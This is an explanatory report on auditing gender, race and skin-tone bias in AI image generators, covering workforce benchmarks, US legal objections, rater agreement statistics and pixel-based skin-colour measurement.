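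These results support matching images to what people believe about the workforce, which may differ from the actual workforce. Someone who wrongly thinks that most pharmacists are men might be satisfied with pictures of men, and seeing more of them could strengthen that belief. Richter and colleagues also say that users' preferences can't settle what is ethically right. A further 14% of responses favoured a picture containing only the majority gender, which for Australian pharmacists would mean ten women, perhaps because those participants wanted to see a typical member of the group.

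Most users ask for one pharmacist, and a picture of one person can't reflect a proportion such as 64% female. The usual reply is to apply the proportion across all the pictures a model produces. If the model chose gender at random with the right probabilities, about 64 of every 100 users would get a woman. Individual users might never notice, but the pictures they put on websites and leaflets would be in proportion overall.

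This works only if the model varies its choice. A model that always drew the most common type of pharmacist would show only women, which would be inaccurate even though every picture was plausible. Random choice also gives some people a picture that doesn't suit their purpose, but they can ask for a particular gender or, in some proposed systems, set a target mix.

Whether a model's images look biased depends on which workforce they are compared with. The prompt "a pharmacist" doesn't name a country, and a model that matched Australia's workforce would be badly wrong for Saudi Arabia's. Mucher and colleagues give a similar example for race. One model they tested drew many more Asian people than expected from the US census, but a worldwide benchmark would also include many more.

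The prompt often specifies which population to compare the images with, as "Australian pharmacist" does. When it doesn't, someone has to choose, and a developer could use the population where the user is located or a worldwide average. The choice matters more for some jobs than for others. According to the BMJ Group, white doctors make up 58% of the UK specialist register and 56% of doctors in the US, so the white share is nearly the same in either country. The share identifying as Asian differs more, at 28% in the UK and 19% in the US.

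However, naming the country may not be enough. In Saudi Arabia, women's share of community pharmacists was about half their share of the whole profession. The date matters too, because a model that kept using the 2016 Saudi figure would have been ten percentage points out by 2021. Developers still have to choose a benchmark, though official statistics make that choice easier to check.

**Matching the current workforce can preserve past exclusion.** South Africa's register of pharmacists still reflects apartheid, which restricted access to pharmacy education for people who weren't white. In the survey by Modau and colleagues, 43% of white pharmacists were over 50, compared with 10% of other pharmacists. A model that copied today's register would reproduce the effects of those restrictions, in a country where about four in five people are Black. Mucher and colleagues raise the same problem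 with American lawyers, of whom only 5% are Black.

A defender of matching can answer that depicting a workforce accurately doesn't mean approving of its makeup. Showing a profession as diverse might even hide an injustice by suggesting that it had already ended. The benchmark can also change with the workforce. In Britain, the share of pharmacists from ethnic minorities rose from 15% in 1975 to 49% in 2017, and images matched to the register would have changed accordingly.

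That answer is weaker if the pictures influence people. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), researchers showed participants six generated images and then measured their bias. Sets with equal numbers of men and women, or with one person from each of six races, reduced bias compared with seeing no AI images. The researchers compared these balanced sets with completely one-sided ones, so the experiment can't show whether a set that matched the workforce would have worked as well.

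For Australian pharmacists, the disagreement over whether images should match the workforce or show equal shares has little bearing on gender. DALL-E 3 drew no women in 30 portraits, when matching the workforce would require about 19 and equal shares would require 15. The disagreement matters much more for Indigenous pharmacists, because a model could match the workforce while almost never showing one.

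### The American legal objection

In the United States, a government that required an image model to produce a particular racial mix could run into constitutional problems. Mucher and colleagues cite the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard's admissions policy, in which the Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". Racial balancing means adjusting who is included to match the racial proportions of a wider community. Mucher and colleagues add that making a company meet demographic targets in its pictures could count as compelled speech, because the company would have to express a message it hadn't chosen.

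This objection applies to matching the workforce's demographics as well as to requiring equal shares. A rule that 5% of generated lawyers must be Black is still a racial target, even if the number comes from official statistics.

The first main reply is that the Harvard case was about real applicants competing for limited places, whereas drawing a Black pharmacist doesn't take a place from anyone. This weakens the comparison with admissions but doesn't resolve the compelled-speech problem. The second is that the constitutional limits apply mainly to governments. A company that decides for itself to draw more women or more Black lawyers is choosing its own message, so the compelled-speech argument would tend to protect it.

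Mucher and colleagues propose that public bodies measure the racial mix without prescribing one. They argue that the constitutional ban covers sorting people by race to hand out benefits or burdens, not investigating possible discrimination. American courts have long accepted tests for discrimination in housing and employment, and New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Courts have been more willing to let governments demand facts about how a system works than opinions about whether its content is harmful.

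Under this approach, a school district could see how the lawyers in a model's images compare with the profession and the local population before deciding whether to buy the model. Rejecting every model that missed a fixed racial percentage would carry more legal risk, because the district would then be using the audit to enforce a target.

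## Judging race and ethnicity in a face that belongs to nobody

To compare a model's pharmacists with a real workforce by race, someone has to assign a race to each generated pharmacist. "Race" can mean several things, however, and a picture has only some of them. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, borrow a scheme from sociology that treats these meanings as separate variables, which can disagree even for one person. Five notions matter for generated faces:

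| Notion | What it depends on | Does a generated face have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified race | The person's own answer | No |
| Observed race | Other people's judgement | Yes, from appearance alone |
| Ethnicity | Shared culture, language or origin | No, though clothing or setting may suggest one |
| Ancestry | Where the person's forebears came from | No |
| Skin tone | The colour of the skin | Yes, as depicted |

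Workforce statistics usually record self-identified race or ethnicity. In the US census, interviewers judged people's race until 1960, when the Census Bureau began asking people to identify themselves. Hanna and colleagues cite health research in which people's own answers differed from their medical records or death certificates.

Audits of generated faces tend to compare the race observers see in the pictures with the race real workers report for themselves. Choi, Chung and Sun (2026) made this comparison for critical care doctors in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*. Two reviewers judged the race of the generated doctors, while the figures for real American doctors came from self-reports.

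The mismatch could make an accurate model look biased. Suppose 10% of a workforce identify as Hispanic, and raters looking at their photographs would label half of them white. A model that reproduced the workforce perfectly would then seem to underrepresent Hispanic people by five percentage points and overrepresent white people by the same amount. Researchers could avoid this by having the same raters label photographs of real pharmacists for comparison.

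Observed race is still worth measuring. Hanna and colleagues list it as a suitable measure for studying discrimination, which often depends on how others perceive a person's race. Similarly, pictures of pharmacists affect viewers through the race those viewers perceive.

### Three hard cases

An audit of skin tone would group a light-skinned East Asian pharmacist with a white one. The Australian pharmacist study has "ethnicity" in its title, but its figure of 93.5% is for light skin, so it would include any light-skinned East Asian pharmacists. In the companion study of cardiologists, at least two of the 32 portraits showed someone with light skin whom the reviewers didn't class as Caucasian.

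People with the same racial label can also differ widely in skin tone. In Balestri's audit of neutral prompts, the face-analysis program classed about 96% of the people from both models as white. For the prompt "a person", 71% of the people from Google's model fell into the third-lightest of six skin types or a darker one, compared with 6% from OpenAI's. Even if everyone from Google's model who wasn't labelled white had come from that prompt, more than half of Google's pictures for it would still show a person labelled white with skin in that darker range. Make-up may account for some of the difference.

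If a scheme offers only Black and white, a rater has to mislabel a dark-skinned South Asian pharmacist or leave them out. That would be a serious gap in Britain, where most pharmacists from ethnic minorities are Asian. Adding a South Asian category helps, but in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) point out that it should include people from north-east India, some of whom look East Asian to outsiders. They also describe a published scheme that put people with origins in sub-Saharan Africa, India and Bangladesh into one group.

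"Hispanic" describes a connection to the Spanish-speaking world, and Hispanic people can have any appearance. US federal standards treated it as an ethnicity, separate from race, until a 2024 revision listed it alongside the racial categories in a single question. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a race but include it alongside White, Black and Asian because the US has a large Latino population. Since each face gets only one label, a rater has to choose between "White" and "Hispanic", though a real person might identify as both. The raters can only judge whether a face fits a common idea of what Hispanic people look like.

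### How raters, programs and chatbots assign a label

Human raters usually work independently and then settle their disagreements. In Raza and colleagues' study, four raters of varied gender and ethnicity settled theirs by discussion. Choi and colleagues' reviewers used the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised photographs, as a reference. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), three people labelled each video and the majority decided. The labellers could also answer "Other" or "Can't answer", because the researchers consider it "inherently impossible" to judge someone's racial identity from appearance.

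Clothing can influence which race people assign to a face. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) showed participants computer-blended faces that ranged from white to Black, with either business clothes or a janitor's uniform. Participants were more likely to call a face white when it was shown with business clothes, especially if the face was racially ambiguous. The effect was small. For a face that would otherwise divide participants evenly, the two experiments' results imply a difference of roughly four to seven percentage points between the outfits. A pharmacist's white coat might have a similar effect, but the researchers didn't test one.

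Face-analysis programs learn from photographs that people have labelled, so they pick up the labellers' idea of each race. Khan and Fu trained one program on each of four datasets that all used the categories Black, white, Asian and South Asian. On new photographs from its own dataset, each program matched the labels 81% to 93% of the time. On the other three datasets, the averages fell to between 72% and 81%.

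Khan and Fu tested whether the programs disagreed simply because each had seen different kinds of faces. They split each dataset into thirds and trained a new program on each third. For three of the four datasets, the new programs trained on the same dataset agreed with one another more than the original four did, despite having much less data. This suggests that the datasets' labellers had applied different rules under the same category names.

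More recently, researchers have used multimodal chatbots, which accept pictures as well as text, to do the labelling. Mucher and colleagues sent each picture to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it to answer with exactly one of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. This method is cheap enough to use on tens of thousands of pictures, but the chatbot could mark a face as ambiguous only by answering "Other".

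*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) combined the two automatic methods to label nearly 200 million people in a collection of web images used to train image generators. Three multimodal models labelled a sample, and the researchers kept only the pictures on which all three agreed. They then trained a faster program on those pictures. The program matched the agreed labels 87.4% of the time on pictures held back for testing, but requiring agreement had removed many of the hardest faces.

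### Agreement beyond chance

A generated face has no true race, so researchers check whether different raters give it the same label, since they can't check whether the label is correct. The simplest measure is the percentage of pictures on which two raters agree. This can be misleading when most of the faces appear to be the same race, because two raters who labeled nearly every face white without looking would still agree on nearly all of them.

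Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters label 100 generated pharmacists:

| | Rater B: white | Rater B: not white |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: white** | 85 | 5 |
| **Rater A: not white** | 5 | 5 |

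Two raters agree on 90 of 100 pictures, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Each rater calls 90% of the people white. By chance they would both say "white" for 0.9 × 0.9 of the pictures and both say "not white" for 0.1 × 0.1, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each rater had called half the people white, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. This makes kappas from different sets of pictures hard to compare, and pictures from a model that generates almost only white people will tend to have low kappas.

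In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, two people agreed on the apparent age of 89% of the figures, but kappa was only 0.38 because nearly all the figures looked between 20 and 30. They agreed on gender for every figure but on race for only 68%, with a kappa of 0.53. The researchers thought the disagreement over race was probably because many figures looked biracial or ethnically ambiguous, and they dropped race from their analysis.

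For more than two raters, researchers often use a related measure, Fleiss' kappa. The main results for race are:

| Study | Pictures | Who was compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mucher and colleagues | Generated portraits | Two people | 0.786 |
| Mucher and colleagues | Generated portraits | People and Gemini, on average | 0.715 |
| Mucher and colleagues | Generated portraits, Hispanic category only | Two people and Gemini (Fleiss) | 0.463 |
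| Raza and colleagues | Generated workers | Four people (Fleiss) | 0.74 |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Web images | Two people | 0.654 |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Web images | People and a trained program, on average | 0.638 |
| *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* | Generated videos | Two people | 0.53 |

The automatic labels agreed with people slightly less well than people agreed with one another, so much of the disagreement seems to come from the task itself, and a better program might not remove it. Girrbach and colleagues found that both people and the program tended to confuse white, Latino and Middle Eastern faces with one another, and East Asian faces with Southeast Asian ones.

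Researchers also describe similar kappas differently. Mucher and colleagues call 0.715 "substantial" agreement, while Choi and colleagues, using another scale, call 0.71 "moderate".

Choi and colleagues report kappas from 0.44 to 0.87, depending on the image model and the speciality, but don't say whether these are for race or sex. The lowest is hard to reconcile with their statement that the reviewers disagreed on fewer than 3% of pictures. Given the mix of people in that set, a kappa of 0.44 would imply that the reviewers disagreed about sex in roughly 10% of pictures, or about whether the person was white in roughly 27%.

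High agreement can also reflect a shared stereotype. Khan and Fu ran their four programs on photographs they had collected, a few dozen for each of eight ethnic groups. Agreement (kappa) was 0.96 for Koreans but 0.47 for Filipinos, and 0.89 for Gambians but 0.58 for Ethiopians. They suspect that the datasets contain a narrow range of Asian and Black faces, which makes those categories look clearer than they are. An image model that drew only the most stereotypical members of each group would therefore be the easiest to audit, because the programs would agree most about its faces.

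### An audit using jobs, places and surnames

Mucher and colleagues audited Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs. Their prompts asked for a person who works in a certain job, comes from a certain place or has a certain surname. None mentioned race, but US census data gives the racial mix for each job, place and name. They used 50 prompts of each kind, choosing from the jobs, places and surnames most common in each racial group. Each model produced 100 pictures per prompt, which made 15,000 per model and 45,000 in all.

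Every prompt also asked for a photorealistic, ID-style portrait with a neutral expression and a clean background. This format makes faces easier to label and probably removes many of the clues to status that a workplace scene would contain. The results may therefore not apply to the pictures people usually want, such as a pharmacist standing at a counter.

To check Gemini's labels, two members of the research team labelled 300 randomly chosen pictures. They disagreed with Gemini most about who was Hispanic. Of those disagreements, 59% were between Hispanic and white and 33% between Hispanic and Asian. Gemini used the Hispanic label more often than either person did.

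The table shows the average total variation distance between the racial mix in each model's pictures and the census, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. With 100 pictures per prompt, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.06 if the racial mix were like that of the US population.

| Model | All prompts | Jobs | Places | Surnames | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
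| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.299 | 0.302 | Too many | Too few |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.299 | Too many | Too few |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.523 | Too few | Too few |

The shortage of Black people was the most consistent result. It was most severe in Imagen 4 Fast, which produced 172 pictures of people Gemini labelled Black. That model fell short of the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the shortfall. Even if Gemini had missed half of the Black people, they would still make up only about 2% of the pictures.

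The figures for Hispanic people are much less reliable. Imagen 4 Fast was the only model that consistently drew more Hispanic people than the census share when given a place, but some of them might have looked white to a human rater. In that case, the model's surplus of white people would be even larger than the audit found.

The models did better with surnames closely tied to one national origin. For "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", the distance was below 0.1 in all three models. They drew too few Black people for "Charles", one of the surnames with a higher share of Black Americans. Imagen 4 Fast also drew far too few Black people for "a person from Baltimore".

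### The case for replacing race with skin tone

Because raters disagree so much about race, some researchers prefer to audit skin tone. In *AI-Face*, Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) labelled more than a million generated faces by skin tone. They argue that ethnicity is subjective and can separate people who look the same. They give the example of an African American and an African, who may have similar faces but belong to different racial categories.

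The argument starts from the claim that an audit should measure something visible in the picture. Skin tone is visible, while racial categories change between countries and over time. Khan and Fu note that someone who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil. Skin tone also varies continuously, so researchers needn't assign each face to one of four or five categories. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) notes that software can compute skin tone without human raters.

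A further premise is that skin tone matters socially in its own right. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) treats darker and less red skin as a sign of a higher risk of discrimination. An audit that measures only race would not detect that a model drew Black pharmacists only with light skin. Skin tone could seem a better choice than race if it is easier to measure, less tied to one culture and closely linked to discrimination.

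Skin tone measurements are less reliable than they seem, because lighting and make-up change the colour that software records. A more basic problem is that skin tone and race can lead to opposite conclusions about how biased a model is. Of the three models in Mucher and colleagues' audit, Stable Diffusion had the racial mix furthest from the census, but it also had the most varied skin tones and the darkest on average. Someone who looked only at skin tone might have judged it the least biased.

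Researchers sometimes treat skin tone as interchangeable with race or ethnicity. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses "ethnic bias" to mean an uneven spread across six skin types. The researchers brought this measure close to zero for Stable Diffusion, but a model could achieve the same result without drawing any East Asian people. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* warns against equating skin tone with racial or ethnic identity. It also reports that Stable Diffusion's pictures of people from named racial and ethnic groups had especially uniform skin tones.

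Replacing race with skin tone would also make the pictures harder to compare with a workforce, because professional registers may record race or ethnicity but rarely skin tone.

Hanna and colleagues raise a related objection to a different proposal, to have software derive new, race-like categories from patterns of segregation. They argue that race has real effects even though societies invented it, so using a substitute evades the problem, and that people will read the new categories as race anyway. Their objection applies to skin tone only when researchers use it as a stand-in for race; they accept it as a measure of one aspect of race. Overall, the evidence favours measuring both race and skin tone, since each can reveal a gap that the other misses.

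### Refusing to assign racial labels

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stable Bias* that invented people have no inherent gender or ethnicity, so researchers shouldn't assign them one. They instead compare two collections of pictures, one generated from prompts that name genders and ethnicities and the other from prompts that name professions, and measure which parts of the first collection the pictures of each profession resemble.

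This avoids a claim that nobody could verify. It also avoids applying one country's racial categories to other countries, which Khan and Fu consider a danger when datasets made in wealthy countries become standard everywhere. Hanna and colleagues add that governments and scientists have long used racial classification to justify slavery, exclusion and eugenics, a reason to ask who is classifying people and why.

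The main drawback is that the results are hard to compare with a workforce. Generated pharmacists might closely resemble the pictures made for "white man", but that doesn't give the percentage who are Black or Asian, which an auditor needs to say how far the pictures are from a professional register. The method also doesn't remove racial categories entirely, because researchers still choose which ethnicities to name in the prompts. And viewers will continue to see race in the pictures, whether or not researchers label it.

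A less drastic option is to leave only the ambiguous faces unlabelled, but this can distort the results. When Girrbach and colleagues kept only their program's higher-confidence labels, the share of people who appeared white rose. Researchers who drop uncertain faces could make a model's output look whiter than it is, unless they report how many they dropped.

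## Measuring skin colour from pixels

A picture of a pharmacist stores a colour for every pixel, so software can measure the skin without anyone deciding what race the pharmacist appears to be. Software also gives the same result each time it processes the same picture, which *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) emphasises as an advantage over human raters. But lighting and make-up also affect the measured colour, and researchers have to choose which pixels to measure and which scale to use.

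### Three scales

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the Fitzpatrick scale, still the most common skin-tone scale, in the 1970s to predict how patients would react to ultraviolet light, not to describe colour. It runs from type I skin, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. The scale began with four types, according to *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023). Types V and VI were added later to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage, but critics still consider the scale skewed towards light skin.

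In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) measured how coarse the Fitzpatrick scale is. They measured the skin of about 1,700 volunteers with a colorimeter, a hand-held device with its own light source, and asked the volunteers to rate themselves. One Fitzpatrick step corresponded to about 15 points of lightness on a 100-point scale. The volunteers' skin ranged from about 30 to 70, a span of fewer than three steps.

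The Monk scale has ten tones, and one step corresponded to about 7 points of lightness. Google released it in 2022 after working with the sociologist Ellis Monk, who wanted to capture the range of skin tones across the Americas without giving raters too many choices. Felix von Luschan's older chart has 36 shades, and neighbouring ones can be hard to tell apart. Cook and colleagues found that the colours at the light end of the Monk scale matched measured skin poorly.

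PERLA, a palette from a research project on ethnicity and race in Latin America, has eleven colours. Balestrio's audit of neutral prompts used all three scales and numbered PERLA so that higher values mean lighter skin, whereas higher values on the other two mean darker skin.

### Lightness, hue and the typology angle

Screens describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, but equal numerical changes in those amounts don't look equally large to people. Researchers therefore usually convert pixels to CIELAB, a colour system designed to make numerical distances match perceived differences more closely. It has three coordinates:

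- L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white).
- a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive).
- b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

Two people's skin can be equally light and still differ in hue, with one pinker and the other more yellow. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, measure this with the hue angle, arctan(b*/a*), which is 0° for pure red and 90° for pure yellow. They applied it to standardised photographs of people who had reported their own ethnicity. Lightness alone separated Black participants from white participants but was much less useful for the other groups. In hue, Asian participants mostly fell on the yellow side of the range, while white and Latino participants were more spread out. A developer who checked only for light and dark skin could cover the whole range of lightness with Black and white people and not notice that Asian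 people were missing.

Image models can also reproduce a skew in skin hue from their training data. In one collection of 70,000 face photographs, only 4.7% showed skin that was both dark and towards the yellow end of the hue range. A diffusion model trained on those photographs produced such skin in 4.6% of its pictures.

Many studies reduce the coordinates to one number, the individual typology angle:

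ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Higher angles mean lighter skin. A face with L* = 65 and b* = 18 has an angle of arctan(15/18), or 39.8°. In a common conversion, anything above 28° counts as Fitzpatrick type I, II or III, so this face would be light. *TrustSkin* (2025) classifies 30° to 55° as medium, which would include this face.

Lighting can move the result further. When Thong and colleagues examined computer-relit versions of a face, L* changed by up to 6 points while the hue angle stayed stable. If dimmer light lowered the example face's L* from 65 to 59, its individual typology angle would drop to arctan(9/18), or 26.6°, which is dark under both schemes.

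The angle also ignores a*, so it misses differences in redness. Its inventors designed it to study tanning in white people and acknowledged that other populations would need a* as well. Researchers still use it. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) converts it into Fitzpatrick types for generated headshots and checks the results against the Monk scale, and *True to Tone?* (2026) uses it to compare photographed people with their virtual copies.

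### From a picture to a skin tone

Balestrio instead looked for the colour on each scale that was closest to the measured skin. The process had five steps:

1. **Correct the lighting.** The software evened out the lightness of the picture, then blended the result half and half with the original to avoid exaggerating texture. Next it removed any overall colour cast, using the brightest background pixels as a guide to what should look white. Many correction methods assume that a whole picture averages out to grey, which would drain the warmth from the skin when a face fills the frame.
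2. **Find the face.** A detection program located the largest face and rotated it to a standard position. It found one in all 3,200 pictures.
3. **Mask out everything except skin.** A second program placed 468 points on the face. The software used them to outline the cheeks, jaw and nose, cut out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and extend the area up over the forehead.
4. **Group the skin pixels.** A clustering algorithm sorted the pixels into four groups of similar colour. Starting with the largest, the software added groups until it had at least 36% of the pixels, then averaged their colours. This was meant to leave out glare and deep shadow.
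5. **Find the nearest scale colour.** The software compared that average with the reference colours of each scale in CIELAB.

The fourth step strongly affects the result. The two largest of four groups always contain at least half the pixels, so the final colour comes from only one or two groups and can leave out up to 64% of the visible skin. Thong and colleagues instead sort the pixels into five groups and keep the three lightest, while Mucher and colleagues average all the skin they can find. These methods could give three different readings for a face with one side in shadow, so tones from different studies aren't directly comparable.

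A more basic objection to the fifth step comes from Schumann and colleagues, who tested a simpler method that averages the skin pixels and picks the nearest Monk colour, and advise against it. The automatic skin detector picked up background and missed parts of faces, particularly dark ones. Even when the researchers selected patches of skin by hand, the results often differed from Monk's own ratings. Balestrio's method masks more carefully and its lighting correction should help, but it still relies on the nearest colour.

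Some researchers try to control the lighting through the prompt. For *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan added "neutral background, daylight" to every prompt. This avoids altering the pixels afterwards, but it depends on the model following the instruction, and the results may not apply to the moodier lighting a model produces by default.

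Researchers correct a photograph to try to recover the person's real skin colour. A generated person has no real skin, so the most sensible target is the tone a viewer would perceive. Viewers seem to allow for lighting. Cook and colleagues showed people photographs of the same faces from three cameras. The photographs' average lightness differed by up to 23 points between cameras, but the viewers' ratings shifted by the equivalent of only 5 or 6 points. Uncorrected pixels would therefore exaggerate how different the same face looked to people from one camera to another.

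### Nearly constant race labels, varying skin tones

Balestrio's face-analysis program classed about 96% of each model's people as white, but measured skin tone varied much more between models and prompts:

| Model and prompt | Women | Mean Monk tone (higher is darker) | Mean PERLA tone (higher is lighter) | Fitzpatrick I–II | III | IV–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "a human being" | 0.8% | 3.50 | 9.05 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
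| OpenAI, "a person" | 36.2% | 3.52 | 8.90 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| OpenAI, "an individual" | 8.0% | 3.85 | 8.75 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| OpenAI, "someone" | 72.5% | 3.42 | 8.91 | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Google, "a human being" | 86.5% | 4.16 | 8.68 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Google, "a person" | 99.0% | 5.14 | 7.82 | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| Google, "an individual" | 89.8% | 4.46 | 8.05 | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Google, "someone" | 99.5% | 4.49 | 8.51 | 69% | 20% | 11% |

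On all three scales, the people in Google's images measure darker than those in OpenAI's for every prompt. The average difference is about one Monk step. Balestrio cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background changed apparent skin tone by more than that. Lighting could therefore account for much of the gap if Google's model tends to use warmer or dimmer light and the correction does not fully remove its effect.

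Which model's output appears more varied in skin tone depends on the scale. For "a person", OpenAI's people look far more diverse on the Monk scale, with a standard deviation of 1.48 compared with 0.61 for Google. On PERLA, Google's standard deviation is higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.78 for OpenAI. Part of the reason may be that the lighter Monk colours match real skin poorly, so small differences between pale faces could place them on distant steps of the scale.

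The race labels also match the measured skin tones poorly. The program labelled 38 of OpenAI's people Black, but only about four of that model's 1,600 pictures showed skin of type IV or darker, so at least 34 of the people labelled Black must have been measured as type I, II or III. Google's model produced about 33 people with type V or VI skin, and the program labelled none of them Black.

Either measurement could be wrong. The program may have misread some faces, or relied on features other than skin. The lighting correction, which evens out lightness, may have brightened dark skin as well as badly lit skin. Fitzpatrick's types describe how skin reacts to sunlight. The colours that stand for them were added later, and a different set would give different counts. Balestrio has published the pictures and the code, so other researchers could check the measurements.

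Mucher and colleagues found a similar spread within a single racial label. Among the people their chatbot labelled Black, the average L* was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. The gap of almost 19 points is nearly half the range that Cook and colleagues measured in real people. In Flux Schnell's images, people labelled Black also tended to have lighter skin when the prompt named a job than when it named a place or surname. Among the job prompts, though, there was no statistically significant link between lighter skin and higher pay.

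### Make-up and the link with gender

Balestrio reports that women had darker skin than men across models and prompts, and suspects that the women's make-up explains at least part of the difference. Blush and other warm-toned make-up go on the cheeks, which the mask includes. Blush raises a*, the red coordinate, so a cheek with blush can be closest to a darker colour on the scale even if its lightness has barely changed. The men more often appeared in flat or cool light.

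People, unlike the software, may see pinker skin as lighter. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, volunteers with pinker skin rated themselves slightly lighter than others with the same measured lightness. A woman wearing blush could therefore look lighter to viewers while the software records her as darker. Balestrio did not try to separate make-up from skin colour. Measuring only the forehead, where people wear less blush, would be one way to start.

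The published averages suggest another explanation. Google's model drew mostly women and had darker skin overall, while OpenAI's drew mostly men and had lighter skin. Suppose that neither model gave women darker skin than men, and that everyone simply had their model's average tone. Pooling the two sets of pictures would still make women look darker, because most of the women came from Google:

women: (1,499 × 4.56 + 470 × 3.57) / 1,969 ≈ 4.32

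men: (101 × 4.56 + 1,130 × 3.57) / 1,231 ≈ 3.65

That is a difference of about two-thirds of a Monk step with no link between gender and skin tone inside either model.

OpenAI's pictures allow a rough test of whether the model gives women darker skin. The share of women rose from 0.8% for "a human being" to 72.5% for "someone". If the model gave women noticeably darker skin, the average should have darkened, but it went from 3.50 to 3.42 on the Monk scale, a difference small enough to be chance. If the change of wording had no other effect on skin tone, the data are compatible with women being darker by at most about a fifth of a step. On the PERLA scale, the average darkened slightly, from 9.05 to 8.91. Gender and skin tone could still be linked in Google's pictures, but the averages by prompt don't establish that.

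Software that assigns gender can add another error. Thong and colleagues altered 30,000 photographs to make the skin lighter and ran them through four gender classifiers. All four became more likely to label men as women. The accuracy of Amazon's classifier on men, for example, fell from 94.8% to 90.7%. Balestrio used a different program, but if it makes the same error, it will have counted some light-skinned men as women, which would hide part of any real tendency to draw women darker than men.

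### How the rater changes the rating

Asking people to judge skin tone avoids some of these problems, but their ratings can vary by region. Schumann and colleagues asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to rate the same pictures on the Monk scale. For one person pictured, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. This is weak evidence on its own, because only three of the 36 comparisons between the two groups were statistically significant, and about two would be expected by chance. A larger test with trained workers in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines gave firmer evidence of regional differences, though they were modest. The median rating across all five countries was within one step of Monk's own rating for 94.7% of the people shown.

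Cook and colleagues compared skin tone ratings with colorimeter readings. When volunteers rated themselves, white people chose tones more than one step lighter on the Monk scale than Black people whose skin was equally light. In a second experiment, about 1,500 people rated photographs of four Black and four white people. Black raters chose tones about a third of a step lighter than white raters did.

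The largest bias in the study came from the race of the person in the photograph. At the same measured lightness, raters placed Black people about two Monk steps darker than white people, and raters of every race did this. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because the study used only eight faces. Showing the Monk scale on a white background instead of a grey one also made volunteers rate themselves 0.7 steps lighter.

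*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) found no significant effect of raters' own skin tone. The study had 165 participants, 78% of them white, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as a third of a step. Raters' certainty did depend on whether the scale ran from light to dark or from dark to light.

Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two raters in each of five regions. This should average out differences between regions, but it can't remove a bias that all the raters share. Cook and colleagues make this objection because about 250 diverse raters per picture still judged Black people darker than white people with equally light skin.

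### What "light, mid, dark" leaves out

Pixel measurements are most useful for large differences between pictures processed the same way. They support the claim that OpenAI's model almost never drew dark-skinned people for Balestrio's neutral prompts. Even if the software wrongly lightened all 38 people labelled Black, people with type IV skin or darker would make up less than 3% of the pictures. The measurements can't show what share of the people would look Black or Asian to a viewer. A difference of half a Monk step could also come from lighting, make-up or the choice of pixels.

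The pharmacist study used a simpler method, in which two reviewers sorted people by eye into light, mid and dark skin. Such broad groups are common. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that recorded skin tone and found that researchers often reduced finer scales to "lighter" and "darker".

The results therefore depend heavily on which skin tones reviewers count as light. In Balestrio's audit, nearly 100% of the people in OpenAI's images and 85% of those in Google's had light skin if "light" means Fitzpatrick types I to III, but 92% and 55% did if it means only types I and II. The 93.5% figure for pharmacists with light skin could also have been much lower under a stricter definition. It doesn't measure hue or show whether those people were all very pale or spread across several tones.

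Apparent race may also have influenced the reviewers. If they judged as Cook and colleagues' raters did, they would have been more likely to call a face light when they saw the person as white. This could have moved people between the light and mid groups. It is less likely to explain why the reviewers put nobody in the dark group, because the same bias would make people who looked Black seem darker.

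## Why checking race and gender separately can miss a missing group

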